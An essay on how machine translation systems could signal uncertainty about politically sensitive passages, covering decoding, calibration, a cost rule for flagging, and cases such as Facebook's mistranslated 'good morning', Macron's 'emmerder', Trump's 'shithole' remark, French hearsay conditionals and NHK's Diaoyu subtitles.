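# How machine translation systems should signal uncertainty about politically sensitive passages

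## How machine translation works and what it can be uncertain about

Machine translation uses software to turn text or speech in one language into another. Examples include Google Translate, the translation buttons on social networks, and general chatbots when a user asks them to translate. Nearly all of them give the reader one fluent version, with no sign of which passages were hard to translate. A human translator can add a footnote, put the original word in brackets, offer a second version, or ask the client a question. A *flag* is any such signal that a specific passage is uncertain or rests on a choice. Flags matter most in political text, where mistranslating a few words can turn an allegation into a fact or a greeting into a threat.

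In October 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian construction worker's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to an article in the Israeli daily Haaretz, preserved as AI Incident Database's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). He had written it as the caption to a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at a building site in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, reported for the Times of Israel that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The officers relied on the automatic translation and on the presence of the bulldozer, a vehicle that attackers had used before. Police realised the mistake only when they questioned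 him, and released him after a few hours. Facebook admitted the error and apologised in a statement printed in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*.

The statement did not give a cause, so linguists had to guess. Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) identified the caption as a colloquial form, literally "may He make them spend the morning", short for a longer blessing. One suggested that the software had swapped a letter and arrived at "slaughter them". Another found a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning", which no speaker would hear in a greeting. A third thought the software had more likely dropped a letter, which gives a word that can mean "hurt". The officers saw two words of Hebrew, and the only nearby sign that the translation might be wrong was a link asking the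 reader to rate it.

### How a system arrives at one version

Two kinds of software do most translation today. Dedicated translation models learn from large collections of sentences paired with their translations, and can do nothing else. General language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text of every sort and translate on request. Both write their output one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes the source text and whatever it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps, which *Cascaded Beam Search* (2023) writes as

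p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where x is the source and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the translation.

No computer can score every possible sequence, and picking the most likely token at each step often produces a poor sentence, because a good opening word can have bad continuations. Dedicated translation models therefore mostly use *beam search*. The program keeps a small number k of partial translations, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results and keeps the best k. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) explains that this pruning is needed because the number of partial translations grows exponentially with each new word. At the end, the program prints the top candidate and deletes the rest.

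*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) includes an example with the English words "the protester". Spanish needs an article here that shows gender, either *el* for a man or *la* for a woman. Suppose the model gives *el* a probability of 0.6 and *la* 0.4. The reader sees *el*, just as they would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. An uncertainty flag would need the difference between these two cases, which the model computes but the translation doesn't show.

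The probability a model assigns to a whole translation is nearly useless by itself as a signal of uncertainty, because a long sentence has many acceptable wordings and the probability is spread over all of them. "The minister resigned on Monday" and "On Monday the minister stepped down" report the same event, but each takes a share of the probability. Even if a model gives each token in a twenty-token sentence a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 0.12, and real figures are of that order or lower. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) drew 10,000 translations at random from a model's own distribution and found that together they covered only 24.9% of the probability. A beam search with k = 5 covered 14.6%, and one with k = 200 covered 22.4%. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the single most likely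 translation holds so little probability that it is close to arbitrary. Both studies used models that are now old, but probability still spreads over many wordings, so a low probability for a whole sentence mostly reflects the number of ways to phrase it. To find doubt about *meaning*, one has to collect many candidates and sort them by what they mean. This is the idea behind *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's sampled outputs spread over different meanings.

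Random draws from a dedicated translation model are much worse than its usual output, so systems do not show readers one now and then to illustrate the alternatives. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found a massive drop in quality when NLLB, a family of dedicated multilingual models, sampled freely instead of searching for likely outputs. Developers have tried other ways of choosing a translation, several of which *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) lists. The most relevant here is *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, in which the program generates a set of candidates and keeps the one with the highest expected usefulness, which in practice means the one that agrees best with the others. This usually gives a better translation, but it works like a vote. If seventy candidates in a hundred treat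 a remark as a joke and thirty treat it as a threat, the joke will probably win, and the reader will never learn about the other reading.

General language models have brought larger candidate pools, but systems still return only one translation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, cautioned that their automatic scores might favour systems that re-rank candidates before submitting one. A year later Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, entered a system for all 23 translation directions of the same annual contest. It prompts a language model to produce and refine a series of candidates for each segment, then has language models compare them in pairs in a round-robin to choose a winner. Such a system has therefore already generated and compared alternatives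 before it discards them. Whether those alternatives differ in the places where a reader needs a warning is a separate and difficult question. But a general model can write a translator's note on request, unlike a dedicated model, which has learned only to produce translations.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

Readers who cannot check a translation against its source judge it by how well it reads. This worked tolerably well when bad machine translations read badly, but models can now write fluent sentences that misstate the source. The probability a model assigns to each next token depends on both the source and the words already written in the target language, and a model can learn which English words follow which from English text alone. The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* describes an extreme case, in which a toy model trained on a small corpus writes almost flawless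 English while getting the source wildly wrong. The model writes good English because English data is plentiful, but it gets the meaning wrong because data in the source language is scarce. Fluency is therefore least reliable as a guide to accuracy when the source is a *low-resource language*, one with little text available for training.

Current systems make such errors in well-resourced languages too. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that leading models mistranslate. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translate it into fluent Czech but use *sestry*, a word for female nurses, though the nurses hold a men's record. An attentive reader may notice the contradiction in the Czech, but cannot tell without the English whether the nurses'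 gender or the record was mistranslated.

The benchmark also measures how far polish misleads judges. Each example comes with a correct human translation and written pass-or-fail rules (in the nurses example, the word must not imply women). When the language model Gemma 4 checked translations against these rules, the human versions passed 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's passed 34.5%. When Gemma 4 rated general quality without seeing the rules, it gave the human versions 78.3 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.3. Bilingual people, in a smaller sample, preferred the human translations even before reading the rules, but only slightly. They scored them 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0, then 90.8 and 68.1 after reading the rules. Some of that shift may be deference to the rules rather than newly noticed errors; Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and contributors may weigh the same problem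 differently.

These percentages do not estimate how often systems mistranslate speeches or news reports. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it, few examples are political, and the human translations pass by design. The mechanism still applies to political text, because a quoted threat or a disputed border does not make the target language harder to write well.

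### Ambiguity, forced choice and error

A translated passage can mislead a reader for three reasons, and each needs a different kind of flag.

*Ambiguity* means that the source supports two or more readings and the available context does not settle which is meant. In a famous Latin oracle, also in the benchmark, a soldier who asks about his future is told, word for word, "you will go you will return never in war you will perish". He comes home if the pause falls before "never" and dies if it falls after. Most of the models tested added a comma in German that has him return safely, which removed the ambiguity that makes it an oracle. The human translator left out the commas and kept both readings open. This is the best solution where the target language allows it, and no flag is needed. Where it does not, the system should show the second reading or ask a question.

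In a *forced choice*, the source is clear, but the target language has no equivalent expression, so the translator must add or lose something. Turkish can mark on the verb that the speaker is reporting or inferring something instead of vouching for it. One form of this marking is the ending *-muş*, which Zouhar and colleagues mention as having no English equivalent. *Bakan rüşvet almış* means that the minister took a bribe, as far as the speaker has heard or inferred. Translating this as "The minister took a bribe" drops the reservation, while "The minister reportedly took a bribe" keeps it but suggests that there were reports, when the speaker may have inferred the bribe. The system can use a flag to explain what the original form conveys and what the English adds or loses.

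A *rendering* is one particular translation of a passage, and an *error* is a rendering that the source does not support. The renderings of the Czech nurses and the Facebook greeting are both errors. The greeting does have a rare dictionary sense of attacking at dawn, but the man smiling over his coffee is enough context to rule that sense out. A *critical error* is one that changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm. Researchers divide critical errors further in several ways.

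A wrong translation can look correct. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes a traffic stop in Kansas in September 2017, where a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver who spoke little English, "Can I search the car?" The program produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is grammatical but uses the wrong verb. *Buscar* means to look for something, and when someone ran the Spanish back through Google Translate, it came out as "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs, and a federal court threw out the evidence because the driver had not clearly consented to a search.

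The three overlap somewhat. When an English text never reveals whether a protester is a man or a woman, the Spanish translation must still use a masculine or feminine article. Staliūnaitė and colleagues treat the English sentence as ambiguous. It could also be called a forced choice, because an English reader would not notice anything unclear and the difficulty appears only in translation into Spanish. The flag is the same under either label: the original does not give the person's gender.

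The difference between these cases and error matters more, because better models should make fewer errors, but no improvement will reveal a protester's sex if the text doesn't indicate it. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, meaning that it lies in the data and more training does not reduce it. A good model should therefore split its probability between *el* and *la* when the source leaves the sex open, and strongly favor *la* when the source contains "she". A model can also assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong translation, in which case its alternatives won't reveal the error. In a forced choice, the model may correctly assign a high probability to the best available English while the reader still needs a note, so a single uncertainty score cannot cover all these situations.

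### Stakes

The *stakes* of a passage are how much harm follows if a reader takes a wrong or contestable translation as the speaker's meaning. They vary independently of how hard the passage is to translate. "Rain in the north and east by evening" is ambiguous, since "by evening" may apply only to the east, but misreading it will harm hardly anyone. "We will not close the border" has one reading, yet a translation that drops the "not" could cause a whole town to flee. A system that flags whatever is hard to translate will fill a restaurant review with warnings and may fail to flag the sentence about the border.

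Stakes also depend on who is reading. The mistranslated Facebook caption would have briefly puzzled and then amused a cousin, but it became dangerous when a police officer read it under a picture of a bulldozer. A translation system seldom has any information about its reader, so it has to estimate the stakes from the text and the setting. It also has to check both the source and the translation. Software that scanned only Arabic captions for dangerous content would have passed this one, because the original was "good morning" and the threat appeared only in the Hebrew. When a real threat is mistranslated as a pleasantry, the threat is visible only in the source.

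### Quality estimation and calibration

*Quality estimation* means predicting how good a translation is without a human reference translation. It is the natural starting point for flagging, because a live service has no reference. Its disadvantage is that a quality estimator usually has only a sentence and its translation, whereas a reference settles ambiguities in the source, as Raunak, Kocmi and Post point out in *SLIDE*. A reference can do this because the person who made it had already decided what the speaker meant.

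Comet QE, a well-known estimator of translation quality, gives most translations between 60 and 80 on a scale that nominally runs to 100, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance that the translation is right. On the benchmark examples, it scored Google Translate higher on average than the correct human translations (69.8 against 60.4), although Google Translate passed the rules only about 3% of the time. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the problem. When Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the human-written rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, but it reached only 13.0% when the models first had to write such rules themselves. The human-written rules often give away part of the answer, so the larger gain is inflated. The 13.0% figure is more relevant to flagging, because a system has to find the passages it flags without help.

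*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand passages, about 900 should be right. Calibration differs from accuracy. A weak translator that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, unlike a strong one that reports 99% and is right 95% of the time. Researchers can measure the mismatch in several ways, and a system can be well calibrated in one *language pair* (a source and a target language in a given direction, such as Kannada to English) but poorly calibrated in another.

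### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose a system had calibrated probabilities and a fair idea of the stakes. It would still need a rule for when to interrupt the reader. A simple one weighs the harm that a flag can prevent against the nuisance it causes:

flag when p × L × e > c

Here p is the chance that the reader will be misled without a flag, whether by ambiguity, a forced choice or an error. L is the harm if that happens, e is the share of that harm a flag would prevent, and c is the harm done by an unneeded flag. The expected harm without a flag is p × L, and multiplying it by e gives the part a flag would prevent. A flag is worthwhile when p × L × e exceeds c, so the threshold for p is c / (L × e).

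If e = 1, a flag always works, and if c = 1, L is the number of needless flags that do as much harm as one misled reader. For a weather report with L = 5, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2, so the system should flag a passage only if the chance of misleading the reader is more than one in five. For a quoted accusation with L = 200, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.005. These values of L are only illustrations, and no table of them exists for political speech. With these thresholds, a system that is 99% sure of its translation should leave the weather report unflagged but flag the accusation, because a 1% risk is well below 0.2 but twice 0.005.

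Under this rule, harmless ambiguity can go unmarked. If L is 1, then p × L cannot exceed 1 however high p is, so a flag is never justified. The rule is slightly too strict, since it counts c against every flag, including those that turn out to be needed. Counting c only for unneeded flags gives p × L × e > (1 − p) × c, which lowers the weather threshold from 0.2 to about 0.17 and leaves the accusation threshold at almost exactly 0.005.

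The weak spot is e, the share of the harm that a flag averts. It is near zero for a mark that readers ignore, and the "rate this translation" link under the Facebook post evidently averted nothing. If a flag averts only half the harm, the threshold for flagging the accusation doubles to 0.01. Of passages right at a threshold of 0.005, 199 in 200 would have misled nobody, so a system that follows the rule will produce mostly *false alarms*, flags on passages that needed none. Readers who learn this may start ignoring flags, which would lower e for every later flag, including those that are needed. For the same reason, I would not treat c as a small constant.

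High-stakes flagging therefore depends on estimating small probabilities well, which is where the usual methods are weakest. The difference between a risk of 0.002 and a risk of 0.02 matters little for the weather, but for the accusation the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold for flagging. If a system reports 0.002 when the true risk is 0.02, it doesn't flag the passage, which avoids the harm of 1 from flagging but leaves an expected harm of 4.

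Sampling can easily miss readings with probabilities this low. Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew 128 translations per sentence to measure uncertainty, which is a large number for a live service. Even with that many draws, a reading to which the model gives a probability of 0.005 will not appear about 53% of the time. Testing has the same problem. If the true rate of misleading translations were 0.01, double the 0.005 threshold, a team that checked 200 translated accusations would still find none misleading about 13% of the time. Telling 0.005 from 0.01 with any confidence requires checking thousands of passages for each language pair in which the system is claimed to be calibrated.

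## Quotes, insults, allegations and disputed names

Small risks of mistranslation are hard to estimate, but software can recognise some politically sensitive passages without estimating the risk, because they contain quotation marks, a swear word, a verb form that signals hearsay, or a place name over which governments disagree. A system can check for these features whatever its confidence in the translation. The flag's message to the reader should depend on which feature the system finds.

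### Quotes

The words in a translated quote are the translator's, but readers take them to be the speaker's own because they are inside quotation marks. Headlines make this worse by quoting only a word or two. The Phnom Penh Post headline *Macron vows to 'piss off' unjabbed* quotes two English words, but the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had used the French verb *emmerder*, and journalists disagreed about how to translate it.

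Reuters tells its journalists never to alter a quote except to cut a redundant word or clause. No translation can follow that rule exactly, so the Reuters handbook recommends translating quotes into natural phrasing rather than word for word, in a tone equivalent to the original's. It also advises against translating a quote back into the language the speaker first used. If a French politician gives an interview in French to an American newspaper, a French version made from the printed English will almost certainly differ from what the politician said. In such cases, Reuters prefers reported speech with as few direct quotes as possible.

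Machine translation constantly does what Reuters advises against, which is translating a quote back into its original language. If a French reader opens an English article about Macron and translates it in the browser, the software has only "piss off" to work from. It may well produce *énerver* ("to irritate") or *faire chier* (a vulgar near-synonym), and it will leave the quotation marks around a French phrase that Macron never used. Software could often detect this, since the article usually makes clear who was speaking and in what language. It could then add a note such as "Macron was speaking French. This is a translation back from English, and his wording was different." A system that can search the web should find the original sentence and print that instead.

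Matching the tone may be hardest when a politician is avoiding a question. Ștefan and Nisioi (2026), in *PolERo*, collected 3,574 questions put to five Romanian presidents between 2001 and 2026, and had annotators sort the answers by how directly they replied. They also used a translation model to translate this collection into English and a similar American one into Romanian, then scored the results with xCOMET, an automatic quality estimator. Scores were lowest for *deflections*, which shift the focus to a different point, and *dodges*, which ignore the question. Requests for clarification and open refusals to answer, which tend to follow set formulas, translated reliably.

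This probably overstates the difficulty for current systems, since the translator was a small version of NLLB from 2022. Ștefan and Nisioi inspected the output by hand and found that many of the Romanian translations xCOMET had marked as wrong were acceptable, although deflections remained the most error-prone answers in both directions. Deflections were also much longer than direct answers, which leaves more room for error.

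A second result is harder to attribute to the estimator. The researchers trained a classifier on the Romanian answers and tested it on American interviews. Its score for recognising the type of answer (1 would be perfect) fell from 0.398 when trained on the original Romanian to 0.358 when trained on English translations of the same answers, even though training in the language of the test should help. Translating the American data into Romanian slightly raised the score on Romanian interviews, from 0.399 to 0.412. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to differences between the two countries' political speech, so the drop does not measure translation loss alone.

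In one exchange from the collection, a journalist asked whether forests were a matter of national security. The president replied that they were a matter of *suflet național*, literally "national soul", and that he was confident things would improve. Because he repeated "a matter of national...", the reply sounds like an answer, although it doesn't say whether forests are a security matter. A translator might well write "Our forests are close to the nation's heart". That is a fair translation of the reply by itself, but it loses the repetition, and an English reader would think the president had simply changed the subject.

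A good flag here would describe the wording: "The answer repeats the question's phrase 'a matter of national', with 'soul' in place of 'security'." It should not add that the president dodged the question, which is a political judgement. Even trained annotators working in their own language often disagreed about which answers were deflections. Their agreement was only 0.364, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 1 for requests for clarification.

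### Insults

An insult has a literal meaning, a degree of vulgarity and a degree of contempt. Two languages rarely combine these the same way, so a translator who keeps one often has to change another.

In January 2022 Macron told the newspaper Le Parisien: "Les non-vaccinés, j'ai très envie de les emmerder." He was talking about people unvaccinated against Covid, and his government was restricting their access to much of public life. *Emmerder* comes from *merde*, "shit". The linguist Pierre-Yves Modicom explained in The Wire's *Why Macron's use of the French swear word emmerder is so hard* that the verb lost its literal meaning long ago. It now means "to annoy", with added vulgarity and contempt.

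English-language media's translations of the word varied widely in strength. According to France-Amérique, the Associated Press chose "to bug" and CNN "to really piss off", while the New York Times noted that the French word was more vulgar than its translation. A French journalist tried an online translation tool and got a version in which Macron wanted to "f***" the unvaccinated. Readers of these versions would have disagreed about whether the president had been mildly rude, coarse or sexually threatening.

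None of the usual translations is fully accurate. "Hassle" describes the policy well, since the government did mean to make life inconvenient for these people, but it is too polite. "Piss off" keeps the vulgarity but describes how the targets would feel more than what Macron was doing to them. Modicom argues in The Wire that the first person matters most. A French speaker who says *je t'emmerde*, roughly "to hell with you", is insulting someone, not just describing an effect. Macron softened this with "I very much want to", then added that the government would go on like that "right until the end". Coming from a head of state, the sentence was both an insult and an announcement of policy.

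The surrounding sentences matter too. Macron had just said that he was not in favour of "pissing off the French", as The Connexion's *Emmanuel Macron admits he wants to ‘piss off’ the non-vaccinated* translates it. He then used the same verb, *emmerder*, to make an exception for the non-vaccinated. A system that translates the first *emmerder* as "bothering" and the second as "piss off" loses that contrast, even though each sentence would be acceptable by itself.

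Translation software has probably been trained on few good examples of *emmerder*. Modicom points out that collections of translated text consist mostly of semi-official documents, where the word rarely appears. The European Parliament's proceedings contain it once, translated as "annoy". General language models are also trained on forums and novels, so they probably capture the word's meaning better than dedicated translation models do, but that does not settle which English version to print.

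Developers also cannot simply copy press translations. *Facework in translating and re-narrating vulgar language* (2024) compared how mainstream and alternative media in English and Greek reported Macron's remark. Some writers strengthened the insult and others weakened it, and their ideology influenced the choice. A system trained on such articles could make Macron sound ruder or more polite, depending on which outlets supplied its data.

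The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, came close to an ideal flag when it printed Macron's sentence in French and explained that the verb is vulgar and can mean causing someone hassle or annoying them. A note like this takes one line and lets an English reader correct for whichever translation appears in the headline.

A remark by Donald Trump four years earlier produced an even wider spread. In January 2018, during a meeting with US lawmakers, the president reportedly asked why the country was accepting people from "shithole countries". PRI's *How countries around the world translated Trump* (2018) and South China Morning Post's *Translating Trump* collected versions from around the world, including these:

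| Where it appeared | Meaning of the translation | Main change from the English |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | "shit countries" | very little |
| Sankei, Japan | "countries as dirty as toilets" | spells out the dirt, less vulgar |
| Yonhap, South Korea | "beggars' den" | about poverty, and insults the inhabitants |
| People's Daily, China | "bad" or "rotten countries" | no vulgarity |
| CNA, Taiwan | "countries where birds don't lay eggs" | about barrenness, no vulgarity |
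| Netherlands | "backward countries" | about development, no vulgarity |

These versions differ in meaning as well as strength. A Korean reader would have thought Trump was sneering at poor people, while a Taiwanese reader would have pictured somewhere remote and barren. A flag reading only "the original is more vulgar" would correct the Chinese version but leave the Korean reader with the wrong idea.

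Some of these translators had little choice, but those working in Chinese had more. Language Log's *Translating Trump* (2018) pointed out that Chinese speakers can simply add the word for "countries" to *fènkēng* ("cesspit") or *shǐkēng* ("dung pit"). Khaosod English's *World Media Struggle to Translate Trump's Africa Insult* (2018), an Associated Press story, reported that Chinese state media did use *fenkeng*. The milder "rotten countries" was therefore an editor's decision, and it would have been false to flag it as a case where Chinese lacked an equivalent.

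Japanese gave translators less choice. Global Voices' *Japanese Media Struggles to Translate Trump's Shithole* (2018) lists versions from a dozen outlets, several of which used a word for the pits where farmers once collected excrement for manure. The word is quite close to the literal meaning of "shithole", but a Wall Street Journal journalist who had considered it thought it sounded technical, like something a farmer would say. The BBC's Japanese service used it with a translator's note giving the English word and its literal meaning, so readers could see that Trump had not used a farming term.

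Voice of America's Thai service also explained the word, but added that it showed Trump considered these to be low-class countries. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what he thought, and a translation system should leave it out. Mother Jones' *The Foreign Press Is Having a Hard Time Translating Shithole* (2018) noted that Trump also denied having said this about Haiti. A flag that reads "The English report has 'shithole'" clarifies the vocabulary without presenting a disputed report as fact, as "Trump used the word 'shithole'" would.

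Two recent studies measured how well language models translate insults and slang, though neither tested politicians' speech. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) translated offensive and harmless posts from Singlish, the informal English of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, and gave it worked examples chosen to keep the tone. Human raters scored 200 translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. Malay averaged 4.09, Chinese 3.83 and Tamil only 2.49. The Tamil translations often softened insults or replaced them with polite terms, even where the basic meaning was right.

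Human-approved Tamil translations scored only 3.30, so part of the problem comes from the language pair or from the raters, and Tamil had only two. Singlish slang borrows from Hokkien and Malay, and much of it has no Tamil counterpart. Safety training can also make a model tone down offensive language, and the Tamil ratings do not separate this effect from that of missing counterparts.

People who don't know the target language often check a translation by translating it back and comparing it with the original. This check can be misleading. In the same study, Ge and colleagues automated it with 20 examples. For GPT-4o mini, Tamil scored highest even though people had rated it worst, with a similarity to the original of 80.5 out of 100, against 80.1 for Malay and 77.1 for Chinese. One likely reason is that the similarity measure mostly reflects the topic, and a polite complaint about someone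 has the same topic as a rude one.

For *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. Many were political, including posts about US elections and Black Lives Matter. Classifiers that detect moral themes such as fairness and loyalty did almost as well on the Polish as on the English. A Claude model reviewed about 200 translated posts from each of ten sources and found no problem in 94.6%, a minor problem such as softened tone in 3.9%, and a real error in 1.5%. Because the reviewer came from the same model family as the translator, it may miss the same errors.

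These results are encouraging for counting moral themes across thousands of posts, but they show much less about whether a particular insult kept its strength. A classifier can recognise that a post condemns somebody whether the word is "jerk" or an obscenity. Skórski read through the output and found grammatical Polish in which the slang had shifted in register. The model's instructions include an example of this shift, a tweet about powerful men that ends in "smh", short for "shaking my head", with a sample Polish translation that ends in *no kurwa*, a strong obscenity. Translating a politician's tweet this way would add a swear word the politician didn't use.

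### Allegations

English usually marks an allegation with a word or phrase, such as "allegedly" or "police said". Some languages can do it with the verb form alone, which a translator can easily miss. French journalists, for example, use the conditional for news they cannot confirm. The Language Portal of Canada's *conditionnel mode du verbe*, a guide from the Canadian government's translation bureau, includes the example *La catastrophe aurait fait trente mille morts*, which means that the disaster has reportedly killed thirty thousand people. A word-for-word translation, "The disaster would have killed thirty thousand people", suggests that the disaster did not happen.

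The same form can carry an accusation, as in *Le ministre aurait détourné des fonds*. *Aurait* is the conditional of *avoir* ("to have"), and *détourné* is the past participle of a verb meaning to divert or embezzle. Three English versions are possible:

- "The minister allegedly embezzled funds" keeps the main point, that the writer is passing on a claim without vouching for it. "Allegedly" does imply that someone has made an accusation, whereas the French could also rest on a leak or a rumour.
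- "The minister would have embezzled funds" copies the grammar and reverses the implication. An English reader will expect an "if" and conclude that the minister did not do it.
- "The minister embezzled funds" is the most fluent of the three and presents the accusation as a fact.

According to the linguist Kronning, a writer who uses the form borrows the content from someone else and declines to take responsibility for it. Declining responsibility is weaker than expressing doubt, so translating it as "The minister supposedly embezzled funds" would be too sceptical and would make a neutral newspaper appear to take the minister's side. Spanish and Italian have the same construction, which Spanish grammarians call the "conditional of rumour".

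Human translators often leave out the French conditional's signal that a statement is a reported claim. *How evidential is the epistemic conditional?* (2020) observes that English translations generally do not reproduce it, and adds a small label to its own translations to show where it was. The omission is often harmless. If a sentence begins "According to prosecutors", the reader already knows that the rest is a claim, and adding "allegedly" would be clumsy. But such translations pair many French conditionals with a plain English past tense, and a model trained on them may do the same in a headline that names no source, presenting an allegation as fact.

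German can use the auxiliaries *soll* and *will* to report a claim. *Der Minister soll Gelder veruntreut haben* means that the minister is said to have embezzled funds. But *soll* usually means "is supposed to" or "should", so a careless translation could read "The minister should have embezzled funds", as if he had neglected a duty. With *will* (from *wollen*, "to want"), the claim comes from the subject of the sentence. *Der Minister will das Geld nie gesehen haben* means that the minister claims never to have seen the money.

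German has a subjunctive for reported speech, which can continue over several sentences without another "he said". A newspaper might write: *Die Opposition erhob schwere Vorwürfe. Der Minister habe Gelder veruntreut. Das Geld liege in der Schweiz.* The first sentence reports that the opposition made serious accusations, and the verbs *habe* and *liege* show that the next two are still the opposition's claims. A direct English translation would be "The minister embezzled funds. The money is in Switzerland", which a reader could take as the newspaper's own findings. A careful translator repeats the attribution: "It said that the minister had embezzled funds and that the money was in Switzerland." Software that translates one sentence at a time cannot identify the speaker in the third sentence, but it can still detect from the verb that the claim is reported.

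Turkish has an ending for hearsay and inference, usually cited as *-miş*, and an ordinary past, *-di*, which often suggests direct knowledge, but speakers don't always choose between them on that basis. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that attributed news to a source. Of the answers with one of these endings, 32% used *-miş* when the source was trustworthy, such as a text message from the city council, and 48% did when it was doubtful, such as the lady next door.

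All of these sentences reported second-hand news, so the choice of ending partly showed how far speakers trusted it, which "reportedly" does not express. Speakers chose *-di* about half the time even for gossip from a neighbour, so flagging every *-di* with "the speaker witnessed this" would often be wrong. A safer flag for a passage with *-miş* would read, "The Turkish verb shows that the speaker heard or inferred this. It may also suggest caution about the source."

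The problem also arises in the other direction, because a system translating "The minister took a bribe" into Turkish has to choose an ending, and the English gives little indication of which one. Karakaş and Şimşek gave ten language models a similar choice in 200 sentences and concluded that the models do not reliably follow the human pattern. When the models had to pick between two given words, nine gave usable answers and matched the expected ending 50% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The human answers also score 58% on this measure, so the stronger evidence against the models is that their behaviour changed with the instructions. The model that scored 58% used *-di* in 60% of trusted-source sentences and 44% of doubtful ones when choosing between two words, but in 100% and 98% when it had to write the word itself. Most of the models were small, and none was a leading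 system of 2026.

That was a fill-in-the-blank test, and no published test appears to cover whether current translation systems preserve *-miş* or the French conditional of hearsay. The nearest evidence is for German. Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues tested eleven systems on 20 items of indirect speech in *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020). The systems passed 84.5% of the items on average, ranging from 50% to 100%. With so few items, even a system that passed 19 of 20 could have a true failure rate between near zero and about 25%. Indirect speech also usually includes a verb such as "said", which carries the attribution into English even if the system ignores the subjunctive. A sentence like *Der Minister habe Gelder veruntreut* is a harder test because only the verb form shows that the claim is reported.

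This lack of evidence is odd, because such a test would be easy to build. *Le ministre a détourné des fonds* and *Le ministre aurait détourné des fonds* differ by one word, and a system that translates both the same way has lost the sign that the second is an allegation. A live service could run a similar check by flagging French conditionals whose English translation has no "allegedly", "reportedly" or named source. This would produce some false alarms, because the conditional has other uses. For example, *Sans l'audit, le ministre aurait détourné des fonds* means that without the audit the minister would have embezzled funds. A general language model could probably identify most such cases from context.

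In most cases the system should write "allegedly" without interrupting the reader. A flag is useful when the context leaves both readings open, or when the English word implies more than the original does. The flag for the minister example could read, "The French verb marks this claim as unconfirmed but does not show who made it."

### Disputed names

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used to stream its English television channel with live subtitles in nine other languages. Software turned the English audio into English subtitles, which Google's translation service then translated, according to a Jiji news agency report preserved in the AI Incident Database as *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). On 10 February 2025 the channel was reporting China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. An employee noticed the phrase "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" in the Chinese subtitles,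 along with a statement that Japan controlled the Diaoyu Islands.

The Senkaku Islands are small uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that Japan administers and China claims as Diaoyu. NHK ended its multilingual subtitle service, which had run for almost five years, on the day its subtitles called them the Diaoyu Islands. It also checked the previous week's subtitles and soon found similar cases from the preceding four days, according to AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, blamed "unstable translations" and called for NHK to develop its own translation system urgently, according to a Yomiuri article preserved as AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

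The software hardly made a mistake by the usual standards. Both names denote the same islands, and Chinese speakers normally use Diaoyu. Comparing the subtitle with a human translation would only show which name that translator preferred. The model probably also gave "Diaoyu" a high probability, so a flag based on its uncertainty would not have appeared. Yet the name implied a position on sovereignty that NHK rejects. "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" is especially strange because neither government would combine China's name with Japan's claim.

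The Japanese name can be written in Chinese characters, so the choice was not forced either. NHK could have required that name with a term list, a table of fixed translations that many commercial services accept. This would have been much cheaper than building a new system, which would need the same editorial decision anyway.

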